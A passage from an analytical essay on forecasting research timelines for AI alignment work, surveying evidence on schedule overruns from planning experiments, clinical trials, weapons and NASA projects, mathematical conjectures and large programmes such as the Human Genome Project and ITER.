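| Sample grid, no past average | 525 | 1,017 | 734 |

Seeing the past average before estimating cut the typical error by almost three quarters. Seeing it afterwards also helped, and the two groups did not differ significantly in the statistical sense. The sample grid removed the bias on average, but individual estimates ranged from a couple of minutes to almost two hours, so the typical error didn't improve. More detail about a project can make a team's estimate less optimistic without making it more reliable.

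Participants were equally confident whatever they had received, with a median rating of 4 out of 5. A planner's confidence therefore did not indicate whether an important detail was missing.

The experiment makes the outside view look better than it would in research. The past average came from people doing the same task, and the experimenters had hidden the detail that made everyone else's estimates wrong. No earlier group has attempted an alignment team's problem under the same conditions.

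Other experiments also favour measured durations. In the first two experiments of *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration* (Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld, 2008), students counted paper or wrote essays, and before predicting how long a task would take, they learned how long a similar one had taken them. In a third, participants saw the average time a task had taken others. Predictions became more accurate in all three, unlike in the tutorial study, where students relied on their own recollections. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, but it suggests that a research group would learn more from a log of past projects than from discussing them.

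Deadlines, however, affect when people finish. Students with one week to do the tutorial finished in 4.3 days on average, and those with two weeks took 9.1. The more realistic predictions in the tutorial study did not change how long students took. A deadline could get students to do an hour of work sooner because they could have done it at any time, but it would do less to speed up a proof that nobody knows how to find.

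### Working scientists

The best evidence on professional researchers comes from medicine. For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues emailed the leaders of 4,443 newly registered trials. The 740 who replied gave probabilities that their trial would reach a statistically significant result on its main outcome, recruit as many patients as planned, and close by the date first registered.

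The table compares their forecasts with what happened. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

| Event | Trials with a known result | Average forecast | Actual frequency | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
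| Significant main result | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 |
| Closing on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 |

The trial leaders were far worse at forecasting their schedules than their results. They had some idea which trials would succeed, but those most confident of closing their trials on time were barely more likely to do so than the rest.

Benjamin and colleagues also tested a crude outside view. Among 7,327 other trials with a recorded completion date, 27.3 percent had finished on time. Forecasting a 27.3 percent chance for every trial scored 0.14, much better than the leaders did. That figure was still about twice the actual rate. Survivorship bias may explain part of the gap, because the larger set left out trials that were still running, while the study counted a trial as late once its planned date had passed.

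The numbers are only a rough guide. Just 17 percent of the leaders replied, though they and their trials looked broadly similar to a sample of those who didn't. They weren't paid for accuracy, and some may have felt they had to sound confident. The study also counts a trial that closed one day late the same as one that closed three years late, so it can't be used to calculate an uplift.

*Using evidence when planning for trial recruitment* quotes Muench's Third Law, an old joke among trial researchers that planners should divide the number of promised patients by at least ten. Actual recruitment is better than the joke suggests. Of the 8,093 trials that Benjamin and colleagues used as their base rate, 54 percent had recruited their full target. The recruitment paper also mentions planners who base their numbers on past trials that went well, much as the students thinking aloud recalled mostly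 their successes.

Grant extensions and doctoral completion times are weaker evidence about forecasting because they compare when researchers finish with an official end date, which is a target, often set by somebody else. To measure the planning fallacy, someone also has to ask researchers when they expect to finish, as the thesis study did.

Trials are also an unusual kind of research because their leaders start with a written protocol and a fixed number of patients. Many delays come from recruitment, which has no counterpart in most alignment work. An alignment researcher may have to change methods halfway through or discover that the question was badly posed. It is reasonable to expect the same optimism from alignment researchers, but a forecaster can't use the students' ratio of 1.6 or the trial leaders' 13 percent on-time rate to decide how large a correction to make.

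## How late do research and development projects finish?

The medical trials show how often researchers miss a planned date, but a forecaster also needs to know how late they finish to correct a plan. Some of the oldest records of the length of delays come from engineers who develop weapons, spacecraft and industrial products, because sponsors usually approve a budget and a date for each project.

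Marshall and Meckling (1962), in *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development*, compared early predictions for American weapons with what happened. Both worked at RAND, which advised the US Air Force and relied on such predictions. They studied only operational development, their term for turning ideas and components that have already passed experimental tests into useful equipment. This includes building a jet aircraft but not inventing the first jet engine.

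They left out basic research and exploratory development to keep the subject manageable. They did not think this work was any more predictable, and said they could compile an impressive list of new ideas whose potential the best experts had missed. Their figures therefore describe projects with a specified product, while much alignment research is closer to exploratory work such as inventing the jet engine.

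### What a prediction has to specify

Marshall and Meckling complained that people seldom make checkable predictions about development. An engineer who calls a missile "technically feasible" has said very little, because almost any performance that physics allows is achievable with enough time and money. A predicted date also means little unless the forecaster states the budget and the performance, because a team can finish sooner by spending more or accepting a weaker product.

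Military projects usually sacrificed schedule and budget before performance, because contractors faced heavier penalties for missing performance requirements. Most of the 22 weapons in the study fell short in some respect, often reliability, but the shortfalls were small compared with the delays and extra costs. The delays are therefore a fair measure of how much longer than planned it took to reach the promised performance. A research team without a contract could instead announce a weaker result on the planned date, and its record would show no delay.

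Designs also changed during development. Estimators costed the design as it stood at the time, but a guidance system meant to weigh a few hundred pounds might end up weighing a ton, and a programme planned around 15 test articles might need 45. An estimator could then say that the original figure was for a different product. Marshall and Meckling rejected this excuse because officials had relied on the original estimate, and the same reasoning supports measuring overruns from the decision to build. They believed that design changes caused much larger errors than mistakes in costing a fixed design, although they could not separate the two in their data.

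A NASA mission gives some support for that belief. STEREO, a pair of spacecraft for observing the Sun, began as a 1997 concept with a 40-month schedule but took 70 months, and the satellite's mass roughly tripled in that time. *An Assessment of the Inherent Optimism in Early Conceptual Designs* (Freaner, Bitten and colleagues, 2008) reports that an independent costing method accurately predicted the final cost of $551 million when analysts entered the specifications of the spacecraft as launched, but gave estimates that were far too low when they entered the original concept.

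A precise test such as the AuditBench milestone specifies the performance a research team must reach, but a forecast of when the team will reach it still depends on how many people and how much computing power the team will have.

### How long the delays were

Marshall and Meckling had usable dates for ten of the 22 weapons. For each, they divided the time it took to enter service by the time planners first expected. The ratios were 2.5, 2.0, 1.6, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.3, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.1, with a mean of 1.5. The average delay was two years and the longest was five. Every weapon was late, even though they had chosen dates that made the errors as small as was reasonable. Budget cuts don't explain the delays, because spending on the ten weapons was never held below the original plan.

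Marshall and Meckling thought contractors and the military had strong incentives to be optimistic. Contractors wanted the work, and the military wanted the Department of Defense and Congress to support its proposals. Under the usual contracts, the government covered whatever a project cost, so a contractor faced almost no penalty for a low estimate.

NASA's scientific missions have had smaller delays. Freaner and colleagues cite a study of 40 missions from 1992 to 2007 whose schedules grew by an average of 21.5 percent beyond the reserves already in the plan. In their own sample of ten missions launched from 2000 onward, all ten were late, and schedules grew by an average of 36 percent, or about 16 months, measured from the start of preliminary design. The 40-mission sample included several missions from a period when NASA built simpler, cheaper spacecraft, which may explain part of the difference.

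More than two thirds of the delay in those ten missions was not yet in the schedule when the design was nearly final. At the preliminary design review, the teams expected to finish 2.3 months behind plan on average. At the critical design review, which checks whether a design is stable enough to build, they expected to be 4.9 months behind. They launched 15.6 months behind. A project that appears to be on time halfway through may therefore still finish very late.

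Recent official figures show much shorter delays, but they cover only part of each project. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, reviews NASA's major projects every year. According to GAO's *NASA* (2026), only two of the 18 projects in development reported new delays over the past year, of one month each. This counts only the slippage since the previous report, and NASA doesn't set a project's official baseline until the team has finished its preliminary design and is due to have completed its technology development.

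An experimental aircraft designed to fly faster than sound without a loud boom first flew in October 2025, more than three and a half years behind its original baseline. A radar satellite built with India launched more than two and a half years behind its original baseline. Projects sometimes finish early, as when a probe that studies the edge of the solar system launched three months ahead of its baseline.

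Defence programmes take longer. In its 2026 assessment of major weapons, GAO found that the average time to deliver a capability had risen to more than 12 years. This is the total time from start to delivery, although the headline of Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) treats it as a delay. Calculating an overrun ratio would also require the original plans. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) explains that the average may be too low because several programmes have delayed interim milestones without setting new delivery dates.

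### Newer technology brings longer delays

Marshall and Meckling asked technical experts to sort the 22 weapons by how large a technical advance each required. For each weapon, they then divided the latest estimate of production cost by the earliest. Two analysts separately adjusted these ratios for inflation and for production runs smaller than planned, producing two sets of figures.

| Technical advance | Weapons | Average cost ratio, first analyst | Average cost ratio, second analyst |
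|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Medium | 6 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Large | 10 | 5.0 | 3.4 |

Cargo and tanker aircraft had the smallest cost overruns because they mostly used engines and other parts already in service. Missiles had the largest because they needed new guidance computers and propulsion systems. Before adjustment, one missile's estimated cost had risen almost 58-fold. Marshall and Meckling expected the next generation of missiles to overrun about as much as fighters and bombers, once engineers had experience with the technology. They say that less ambitious projects also had more accurate schedules, but they break down only the cost figures by technical advance.

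*Characteristics and Implications of Forecasting Errors in the Selection of R&D Projects* (Meadows and Marquis, 1968) covers 144 completed projects from five company laboratories, three of them in the chemical industry. At one chemical laboratory, projects suggested by customers cost 1.27 times their estimates on average, those suggested by the marketing department 2.02 times, and those suggested by the laboratory's own staff 2.20 times. Meadows and Marquis thought the difference arose because customers mostly asked for changes to existing products, while researchers proposed harder technical problems. This is plausible, but they didn't measure the difficulty of each project directly.

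Spacecraft engineers rate how new a technology is by its **technology readiness level**, on a nine-point scale that NASA introduced in the 1980s. Level 1 means that researchers have observed and reported a basic principle, and level 9 means that the technology has worked in a real mission. *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design* (Dubos, Saleh and Braun, 2007) uses data from 28 NASA programmes to compare the average level of a spacecraft's components at the start with how far the programme overran its schedule.

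| Level at the start | What engineers had shown | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Components work in a laboratory | 78% |
| 5 | Components work in realistic conditions | 57% |
| 6 | A prototype works in realistic conditions | 20% |
| 7 | A prototype works in space | 19% |
| 8 | The finished system has passed its flight tests | 7% |

Dubos and colleagues fitted a curve to these averages:

average delay = 8.29 × e^(−0.56 × level)

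where a delay of 1 means that the programme took twice as long as planned. Each extra level of readiness cuts the expected delay by about 43 percent. The curve accounts for 94 percent of the variation in the averages, although the researchers warn against reading much into that figure with only 28 programmes.

Conrow (2011), in *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change*, re-examined the same sample and disputed several of these conclusions. According to the summary of his results in El-Khoury and Kenley (2014), *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models*, his own regression of schedule change on readiness level explained only 26 percent of the variation. He also repeated two calculations from a later version of the Dubos study, correcting for the small sample, and got 52 percent for one and 2 percent for the other.

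Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides were trying to explain different things. Dubos and colleagues fitted their curve to five averages, which hide how much programmes at the same level differ from each other. A forecaster working on a single programme has to allow for all of that variation.

Conrow's other main objection is that readiness levels only put technologies in order. The step from 4 to 5 need not equal the step from 7 to 8, so the average that Dubos and colleagues calculated from the levels of each spacecraft's components has no clear meaning. El-Khoury and Kenley add that a level records what engineers have achieved, not how hard the remaining work will be. A technology at level 6 may still need longer and costlier development than one at level 2.

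The direction of the effect is still believable, since a less mature technology has more steps left in which something can go wrong, but the precise percentages are much less trustworthy. Dubos and Saleh later acknowledged in *Spacecraft Technology Portfolio* (2010) that technology maturity alone can't explain the size and variety of delays. They pointed to the number of instruments on a spacecraft, because one late instrument can hold up the rest. On an American infrared satellite system whose launch slipped by as much as six years, engineers had to make 39 modifications to the first sensor, which delayed its delivery by ten months and put the rest of the schedule at risk.

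GAO advised in 1999 that engineers should bring a technology to at least readiness level 7 before building a product around it, but managers often go ahead earlier. The Pentagon has a faster route for urgent programmes, which are supposed to finish within five years. GAO found, according to ExecutiveGov, that nearly half of the 40 programmes that entered this route between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology.

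### Correcting the average leaves a wide spread

Multiplying plans by a standard factor would correct for the average overrun, but Marshall and Meckling warned that substantial errors would remain. Their ten weapons took 1.5 times as long as planned on average, so a forecaster could turn a four-year plan into a six-year forecast. The project would take 4.4 years if it overran as little as the best of the ten, and ten years if it overran as much as the worst. Three of the ten would have missed even the corrected date. Cost overruns varied even more. Among the ten weapons that needed a large technical advance, the first analyst's cost ratios ranged from 1.0 to 14.7, although some of the low ones came from estimates made late in development.

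Meadows and Marquis tested a slightly more flexible correction on cost estimates from two chemical laboratories, fitting the straight line that best predicted actual cost from estimated cost. Even at the more accurate laboratory, the estimates explained only 25 percent of the variance in actual costs. A third laboratory forecast only one year's spending at a time, and its estimates explained between 57 and 74 percent. Staff also estimated each project's chance of technical and commercial success before approval, but these estimates did not usefully separate successful projects from failed ones.

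Meadows and Marquis proposed that managers use the whole distribution of errors in past estimates. At one of these laboratories, a quarter of past projects cost less than 0.8 times their estimate, 38 percent cost no more than their estimate, and a quarter cost more than 2.4 times their estimate. If the laboratory estimates that a new project will cost $10,000, the manager should expect a one in four chance of spending less than $8,000 and a one in four chance of spending more than $24,000.

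This is essentially reference class forecasting, nine years before Kahneman and Tversky described their external approach. It makes choosing a class easier, because the same laboratory's staff will do the new work with much the same knowledge. But it works only if the laboratory has kept its original estimates and its new projects resemble its old ones.

Dubos and colleagues used their spacecraft data in a similar way. For a programme starting at readiness level 6, they suggest adding 30 percent to the schedule for a 50 percent chance of finishing in time, 43 percent for an 80 percent chance, and 56 percent for a 95 percent chance. For a programme starting at level 4, their formulas give a margin of about 130 percent for an 80 percent chance. These figures assume that delays at each level follow a bell curve, which the researchers say their sample was too small to check. If spacecraft delays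 have a fat tail, as IT overruns do, the margins for the safest schedules are too small.

At least for cost, a few NASA projects account for much of the total overrun. GAO's *NASA* (2025) covers 53 major projects that have finished development or been in its final phase since 2009. Development costs grew by less than 15 percent for 30 of them, while three projects connected with the Artemis moon programme accounted for almost half of the total overrun.

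A project's early pace may be a poor guide to how long its later stages take. El-Khoury and Kenley examined 19 NASA aeronautical technologies and found that those that moved quickly from technology readiness level 2 to 3 also tended to move quickly from level 3 to 4, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two times. But early speed barely predicted how long a technology took after level 6. They suggest that this is because laboratory researchers usually hand a technology over around then to engineers building an operational system. Their best forecasting method, which used each technology's own history, reduced the typical error by only 15 percent compared with using the median for all the technologies.

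One extreme case can also distort a small class. In the same data, the standard deviation of the time remaining until full maturity was more than ten years up to level 5 and dropped to 5.6 years at level 6. Much of that drop comes from one aircraft technology, the tiltrotor, which took 22 years to get from level 5 to level 6, so the drop is weaker evidence than it looks that uncertainty falls once a prototype works.

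Forecasts can also affect how long a project takes. Managers use them to decide how many people to assign, so a low estimate leaves a project understaffed. Adding people later disrupts the work while they learn the project. Meadows and Marquis describe a computer simulation by Roberts and Scambos of a project that needed at least 36 months. When planners underestimated the effort by 50 percent, it took 58 months. Although this is only a simulation, it suggests that better forecasts could shorten some projects.

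Some organisations estimated better than others. In Rubin's study of 37 government-sponsored projects, 40 percent of those that used PERT, a method of charting tasks and their dependencies, overran, compared with 71 percent of those that did not. One of the chemical laboratories forecast costs more accurately after it gave control of most projects to teams that combined technical, production and marketing staff. Neither comparison was an experiment, so the teams that adopted new methods may already have been better managed.

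### Projects that never finished

A time overrun can be calculated only for a project that finished, so Marshall and Meckling's ten time ratios cover only weapons that entered service. Their cost figures include some cancelled programmes, because a cost estimate can rise before a programme ends. El-Khoury and Kenley point out that the NASA technologies in their data had all reached at least level 6. Data like these can't be used to estimate how likely a project is to be abandoned, so forecasts based on them are too optimistic. Fox's forecast of seven to ten years would have been too optimistic for the same reason if he had left out the teams that gave up.

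Meadows and Marquis studied failed projects as well as successful ones. They sorted projects into commercial successes, products that did not sell, technical failures, and projects that the company closed for other reasons, such as a shortage of staff. In all three laboratories with the necessary data, the unsuccessful projects as a group had larger cost overruns than the successful ones. A sample that leaves out failures can therefore understate the typical overrun as well as hide how often projects fail. The laboratories spent more than half of their development budgets on projects that did not become commercial successes.

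Some projects fell behind or closed because managers moved their staff to rescue a delayed project. In two of the laboratories, projects that were closed for non-technical reasons used 27 and 10 percent of the development budget. A research group with several agendas and a few key people could have the same problem, and an abandoned agenda would not appear in a list of late projects.

Official totals have a similar gap. NASA's major projects in development were a combined 14 years behind their baselines in GAO's 2026 report. The Orion crew capsule and the two late projects described earlier account for about nine and a half of those years. All three have flown and will drop out of next year's total, so it could fall sharply even if no remaining project does better. GAO will also stop counting the expected overruns of an upgraded moon rocket that NASA has decided to discontinue.

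GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026) concludes that the costliest weapons programmes since 1990 have wasted billions of dollars and often failed to provide a usable capability.

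## How long have open problems and large research programmes taken?

Weapons and spacecraft projects usually have an approved schedule, so auditors can measure how late they finish. Many research problems have no schedule, so a forecaster can only look at how long comparable problems stayed open. Mathematics has some of the best records of this, because mathematicians often publish conjectures, which are precise statements they suspect are true but can't yet prove, and the dates of a conjecture and its proof are usually easy to find.

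### Conjectures without deadlines

AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI may develop, compiled a list of conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated it in 2020. The list gives the year each conjecture first appeared and the year it was resolved, if any. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) reports that the data closely fit a curve with a **half-life** of 117 years, meaning that half of the conjectures were still open 117 years after being posed.

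Many conjectures on the list had no resolution date, and leaving them out would make mathematical progress look much faster than it is. For example, *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists only conjectures that mathematicians have proved since 1960. The first four took 60, 78, 8 and 24 years, an average of 42.5, but that paper's list omits conjectures of the same age that are still unproved.

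AI Impacts used the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. The estimator goes through the ages at which mathematicians solved problems. At each age, it calculates what share of the problems that had lasted that long stayed open, and then multiplies the shares together:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

S(t) is the share of problems still open after *t* years. There is one term for each age up to *t* at which someone solved a problem. In each term, *n* is the number of problems known to have been open just before that age, and *d* is the number solved at that age.

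Suppose mathematicians have solved three of five conjectures, after 10, 30 and 80 years, and the other two are still open after 20 and 50 years. At 10 years, one of the five is solved, so the share still open falls to 4/5. The 20-year-old conjecture then drops out of the calculation, because nobody knows whether it will still be open at 30 years. Three remain at 30 years and one of them is solved, so the share falls to 4/5 × 2/3, or 53 percent. The 50-year-old conjecture drops out in the same way, leaving only one, and the share falls to zero when that one is solved at 80 years. The estimated median is therefore 80 years, whereas the median of the three solved conjectures is 30.

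An exponential curve has a constant **hazard rate**, the yearly chance that a still open problem is solved. A half-life of 117 years gives a rate of about 0.6 percent. A conjecture on this curve has about a 3 percent chance of being solved in the next five years and 6 percent in the next ten, whether it is new or a century old.

Bergal lists several biases. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the half-life look too short. Especially hard conjectures may be better known, which would make it look too long. Recently solved conjectures are probably also easier to remember, and there are few data points for the latter hundred years. It's unclear how far these biases cancel out.

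Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, did a similar study to check a forecast in *New Scientist*. Arbesman and Courtland had used 18 solved problems to estimate a roughly 50 percent chance that someone would settle the P versus NP question by 2024. P versus NP asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Critics objected that the list left out unsolved problems, and that waiting times from past centuries may not apply today because there are now far more mathematicians, with better tools.

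Hisano and Sornette used 144 conjectures, of which 60 had been solved and 84 were still open in January 2012. They found that the number of new conjectures per year had grown by about 2 percent a year, close to the growth rate of the world's population. This growth makes long waits look rarer than they are. A conjecture solved today after a hundred years dates from a time when mathematicians were posing only about a seventh as many conjectures, so few such cases can exist. In mathematical terms, the observed distribution of waiting times is

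P(τ) = C e^(−aτ) f(τ)

where τ is the wait, f(τ) is the underlying distribution, *a* is the growth rate of 0.02, and C is a constant.

They simulated lists of conjectures with this growth built in and looked for a distribution that produced similar data. A hazard rate of 1 percent a year fit reasonably well. It implies an average wait of 100 years but a half-life of about 69, because a minority of very long waits pull up the average. The half-life is the figure to compare with Bergal's 117. Both studies used Wikipedia's conjectures, so the gap between their estimates shows how much the answer depends on the method and on which conjectures people list.

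The studies are least reliable for short waits, which matter most to anyone planning alignment research. Hisano and Sornette removed all waits of less than 20 years before fitting their curves, because problems that mathematicians solve quickly seldom become famous enough to be on a list. They found that a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, fitted about as well as the exponential one. The two have almost the same median, but the exponential gives a 5 percent chance of a solution within five years and the lognormal gives about 1.5 percent.

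Hisano and Sornette put the chance of settling P versus NP by 2024 at 41 percent. They say this allows for the growing number of mathematicians, but a constant 1 percent hazard rate gives the same figure for the 53 years from 1971, when the problem first appeared, to 2024. By 2012, 41 of those years had passed without a solution, so at the same hazard rate the chance of a solution in the remaining 12 years was only about 11 percent. A forecaster who uses a half-life has to count from the date of the forecast. The problem was still unsolved at the end of 2024.

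Bergal suggests that such data could help form a first guess about open theoretical problems in AI, if those problems resemble mathematical ones. A rate of 0.6 to 1 percent a year is probably too low for most alignment milestones, because conjectures usually become famous after many people have failed to resolve them, while researchers tend to choose goals they think they can reach. ARC's result on random networks took between one and four years. AI systems have begun to solve old conjectures, so historical rates could be too low for mathematics as well. But some alignment goals may be harder to reach than a proof of a conjecture, because nobody has yet stated them precisely enough to prove.

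### Five programmes with a goal and a date

Governments sometimes fund research toward a stated goal by a stated date, so any delay can be calculated. The table shows how five of the best-known programmes fared against the first date their planners or champions gave.

| Programme | Goal | First date | Result | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project, from 1990 | Complete sequence of human DNA | About 2005 | 99% of the gene-containing part by 2003, and the rest, except for the Y chromosome, by 2022 | Two and a half years early, or about 17 years late |
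| US war on cancer, from 1971 | A cure for cancer | 1976 | No general cure | 50 years so far |
| Japan's Fifth Generation project, from 1981 | Intelligent computers | About 1991 | Ended in 1992 with prototype reasoning machines | Not reached |
| ITER fusion reactor, from 2006 | Full-power fusion of deuterium and tritium | About 2021 | Under construction, with fusion of these fuels planned from 2039 | At least 18 years |
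| Human Brain Project, from 2013 | Simulation of a human brain | About 2023 | Ended in 2023 with research tools and partial models | Not reached |

In 1969, campaigners bought newspaper advertisements urging President Nixon to aim for a cure for cancer by 1976, the 200th birthday of the US. The law Nixon signed in 1971 expanded cancer research but didn't promise a cure by then. Cancer still has no general cure, but the age-adjusted US death rate from it, which rose until 1991, has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke.

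According to Muehlhauser (2016), Japan announced the Fifth Generation project in 1981 as a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Its engineers built computers that could carry out many steps of logical reasoning at once, but these never came close to understanding language as people do. The European Union's Human Brain Project grew out of neuroscientist Henry Markram's ideas. He had said in 2009 that the human brain could be simulated within ten years. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists criticised the project's aims and management in an open letter, and its leaders later shifted more of the work to shared databases and computing tools.

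The Japanese and European programmes both ended roughly on time because their funding ended then. Closing dates alone would give each an overrun ratio of about 1, even though neither had reached its original goal.

### Why the genome project finished early

The Human Genome Project was the only one of the five that its sponsors declared complete ahead of schedule. In *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy planned to spend about $200 million a year for about 15 years. Researchers already knew how to read DNA, but it cost $2 to $5 per letter (base pair). At those prices, reading the genome's 3 billion letters would have cost $6 billion to $15 billion, at least twice the planned budget. Researchers had read only about 5 million letters of human DNA by then.

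The planners therefore postponed large-scale sequencing until the price fell below 50 cents a letter. They warned that improving existing methods might not be enough, and also funded entirely new ones. For the first five years, they set measurable goals, such as a genetic map with 600 to 1,500 markers. The agencies revised this first plan in 1993 because of what DOE's *U.S. Human Genome Project Research Goals* calls unexpected progress, and researchers finished a map with 3,000 markers in September 1994.

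The cost of sequencing at first fell more slowly than the Human Genome Project's planners had hoped. They wanted it to reach 50 cents a letter by 1995, but it was still about that much in October 1998. By then the project had used eight of its 15 years and finished only about 6 percent of the human sequence. At that average pace, it would have taken more than a century. But its leaders moved the completion date two years earlier, to the end of 2003. By November 2002, laboratories could produce over 1.4 billion letters a year at less than 9 cents each.

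The Human Genome Project finished in April 2003, two and a half years early, and cost $2.7 billion instead of the planned $3 billion, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003). Competition may have helped, since private ventures had announced in 1998 that they would also sequence much of the genome.

The Human Genome Project finished early partly because its goal had changed. The agencies had set out to determine "the complete sequence of human DNA", but by the end the goal was 95 percent of the gene-containing part, at 99.99 percent accuracy. The project covered 99 percent of that part, leaving fewer than 400 gaps and other regions that existing technology couldn't read reliably. *The complete sequence of a human genome* (2022) reports that a later group, the Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium, filled in the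 remaining 8 percent of the whole genome for every chromosome except the Y.

The project took about 12.5 years of a planned 15 if it ended in 2003, an overrun ratio of 0.8, or about 31.5 years if it ended in 2022, a ratio of 2.1. The narrower goal was sensible because the missing regions seemed to contain very few genes, and the accuracy was better than the project's early advisers had been sure was possible. But a bet made in 1990 on a complete sequence by 2005 would have needed an agreed definition of "complete".

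### Why ITER is late

ITER, which is under construction in southern France, also has a measurable goal. It is meant to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, in pulses of 400 seconds. It is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnets to hold plasma, which is gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms. Its fuel will be deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen.

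When the partners signed the ITER agreement in 2006, they expected to build the reactor in ten years and produce a first plasma in 2016, according to the European Parliament's *European Joint Undertaking for ITER and the Development of Fusion Energy*. Physics World gave about 2021 as the hoped-for date for full-power operation with deuterium and tritium. GAO's *Fusion Energy* (2014) reports that by April 2014 the international schedule had moved the start of deuterium-tritium operation to 2027. In 2016 the date moved to 2035, and ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) gives 2039. The expected wait for this milestone was therefore about 15 years in both 2006 and 2024.

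A team can meet an early milestone by postponing work that the final goal depends on, so a forecaster should be careful about treating the early milestone as evidence of progress. In 2016, ITER planned to produce its first plasma by 2025. Physics Today's *ITER costs are pinned down with caveats* reports that an outside review committee found ITER could meet that date only by deferring work on parts needed for deuterium and tritium. ITER later described the planned first plasma as a brief, low-energy test with "relatively minimal scientific value". In 2024 it abandoned that approach and decided to start research in 2034 with a more complete machine.

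ITER's delay also depends on which plan it is measured against. In November 2025 ITER (2025) said it was "somewhat ahead of schedule", and in July 2026 World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported that workers had installed the sixth of nine sections of the reactor's core almost six months early. Both statements compare progress with recent plans. If the 2039 date holds, operation with deuterium and tritium will start 18 years later than hoped in 2006, an overrun ratio of about 2.2.

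ITER's managers blamed the delays on factory closures during the Covid pandemic, parts that were harder to make than expected, quality problems that led to repairs, and overly optimistic planning. GAO found that the expected completion date for the US contribution had slipped by 20 years in the eight years after the agreement. The Department of Energy could not set a firm schedule, partly because its work depended on an international schedule that it considered unreliable.

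### What made the difference

A measurable goal helped researchers track progress on the genome. ITER's goal is just as measurable, and its method was already known and only needed scaling up, but this was not enough to make the project quick. The first tokamak began operating in 1958, and ITER is nearly ten times the size and weight of the largest existing tokamaks.

How the two projects scaled up seems more important. Genome researchers repeated the same operation millions of times in 20 centres, so they could improve the process as they went. A delay at one centre did not have to stop the others, and partial results were useful. ITER's partners are building one enormous machine from parts that often have no precedent, and they can't test it as a whole until most of it is in place. Sequencing became at least 20 times cheaper, while the estimated cost of ITER rose from €5.9 billion in 2006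 to around €20 billion in 2016.

The war on cancer, the Fifth Generation project and the Human Brain Project had a more basic problem, which was that nobody knew how to reach their goals. Cancer is also many diseases, so it was never clear what a single cure would be, and scientists disagreed about what a simulated brain would have to do. More money could pay for more research, but there was no known method to turn into a repeatable process.

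These explanations come from five cases and are easy to construct after the fact. In 1990 even the planners of the genome project weren't sure that sequencing would become cheap enough. A forecaster at the time could have seen that the work was easy to divide up, but not that the price of sequencing would fall from dollars to cents.

A milestone can also come from outside the programme that set out to reach it. In 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California became the first to get more energy out of a fusion reaction than it put directly into the fuel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025). It used lasers, whereas ITER is a tokamak. A forecast of this milestone based on ITER's schedule would have been far too pessimistic, although ITER's goal is a much larger gain sustained for several minutes.

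### Famous cases and abandoned ones

One of the five programmes met its deadline, a success rate of 20 percent. Adding the Apollo programme, which landed astronauts on the Moon about five months before President Kennedy's deadline, would raise the rate to about 33 percent. People remember programmes for spectacular successes or embarrassing failures, so the success rate in a list of famous ones can depend heavily on which ones are included.

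Muehlhauser checked the original sources of early AI forecasts and found that people often remember the best-known ones as more optimistic than they were. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying so. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected human-level machines within 20 years, while 42 percent thought they would take more than 50. Muehlhauser still concludes that many early researchers were too optimistic, but quotations alone would exaggerate how optimistic the field was.

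Reports of failure can also be exaggerated. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, commissioned a review of past attempts to plan decades ahead. The researcher first thought most of the predictions in *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study of population and resources, had been wrong. After reading the book, he concluded that it made no significant predictions that turned out wrong. MIRI says the review covered too few cases to support confident conclusions about long-term planning.

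A better sample would cover every research programme that a sponsor approved over some period, including forgotten ones, and record each one's original goal and date. Such samples are hard to find. Registers of clinical trials come close for medicine, because researchers usually register a trial before they know its result.

The European Union's Innovation Fund, which supports low-carbon technology, offers a rough comparison. Of the 228 projects it initially selected, 40 (about 18 percent) were later cancelled, withdrawn or terminated, according to *ECA Report*, Marinescu's article about an audit by the European Court of Auditors. The final share could be higher because other projects may still fail. But these projects mostly aim to put technologies to commercial use, so the figure is a poor guide to how often sponsors abandon research.

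Even with a complete list, a forecaster couldn't treat abandoned programmes the way AI Impacts treated open conjectures. The Kaplan-Meier estimator assumes that problems which drop out of the calculation would have been as likely to be solved as those that remain. This is reasonable for a conjecture that drops out only because it is young, but much less reasonable for a research programme that lost its funding, since sponsors are more likely to cancel one that is going badly.

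## Which past projects should alignment research be compared with?

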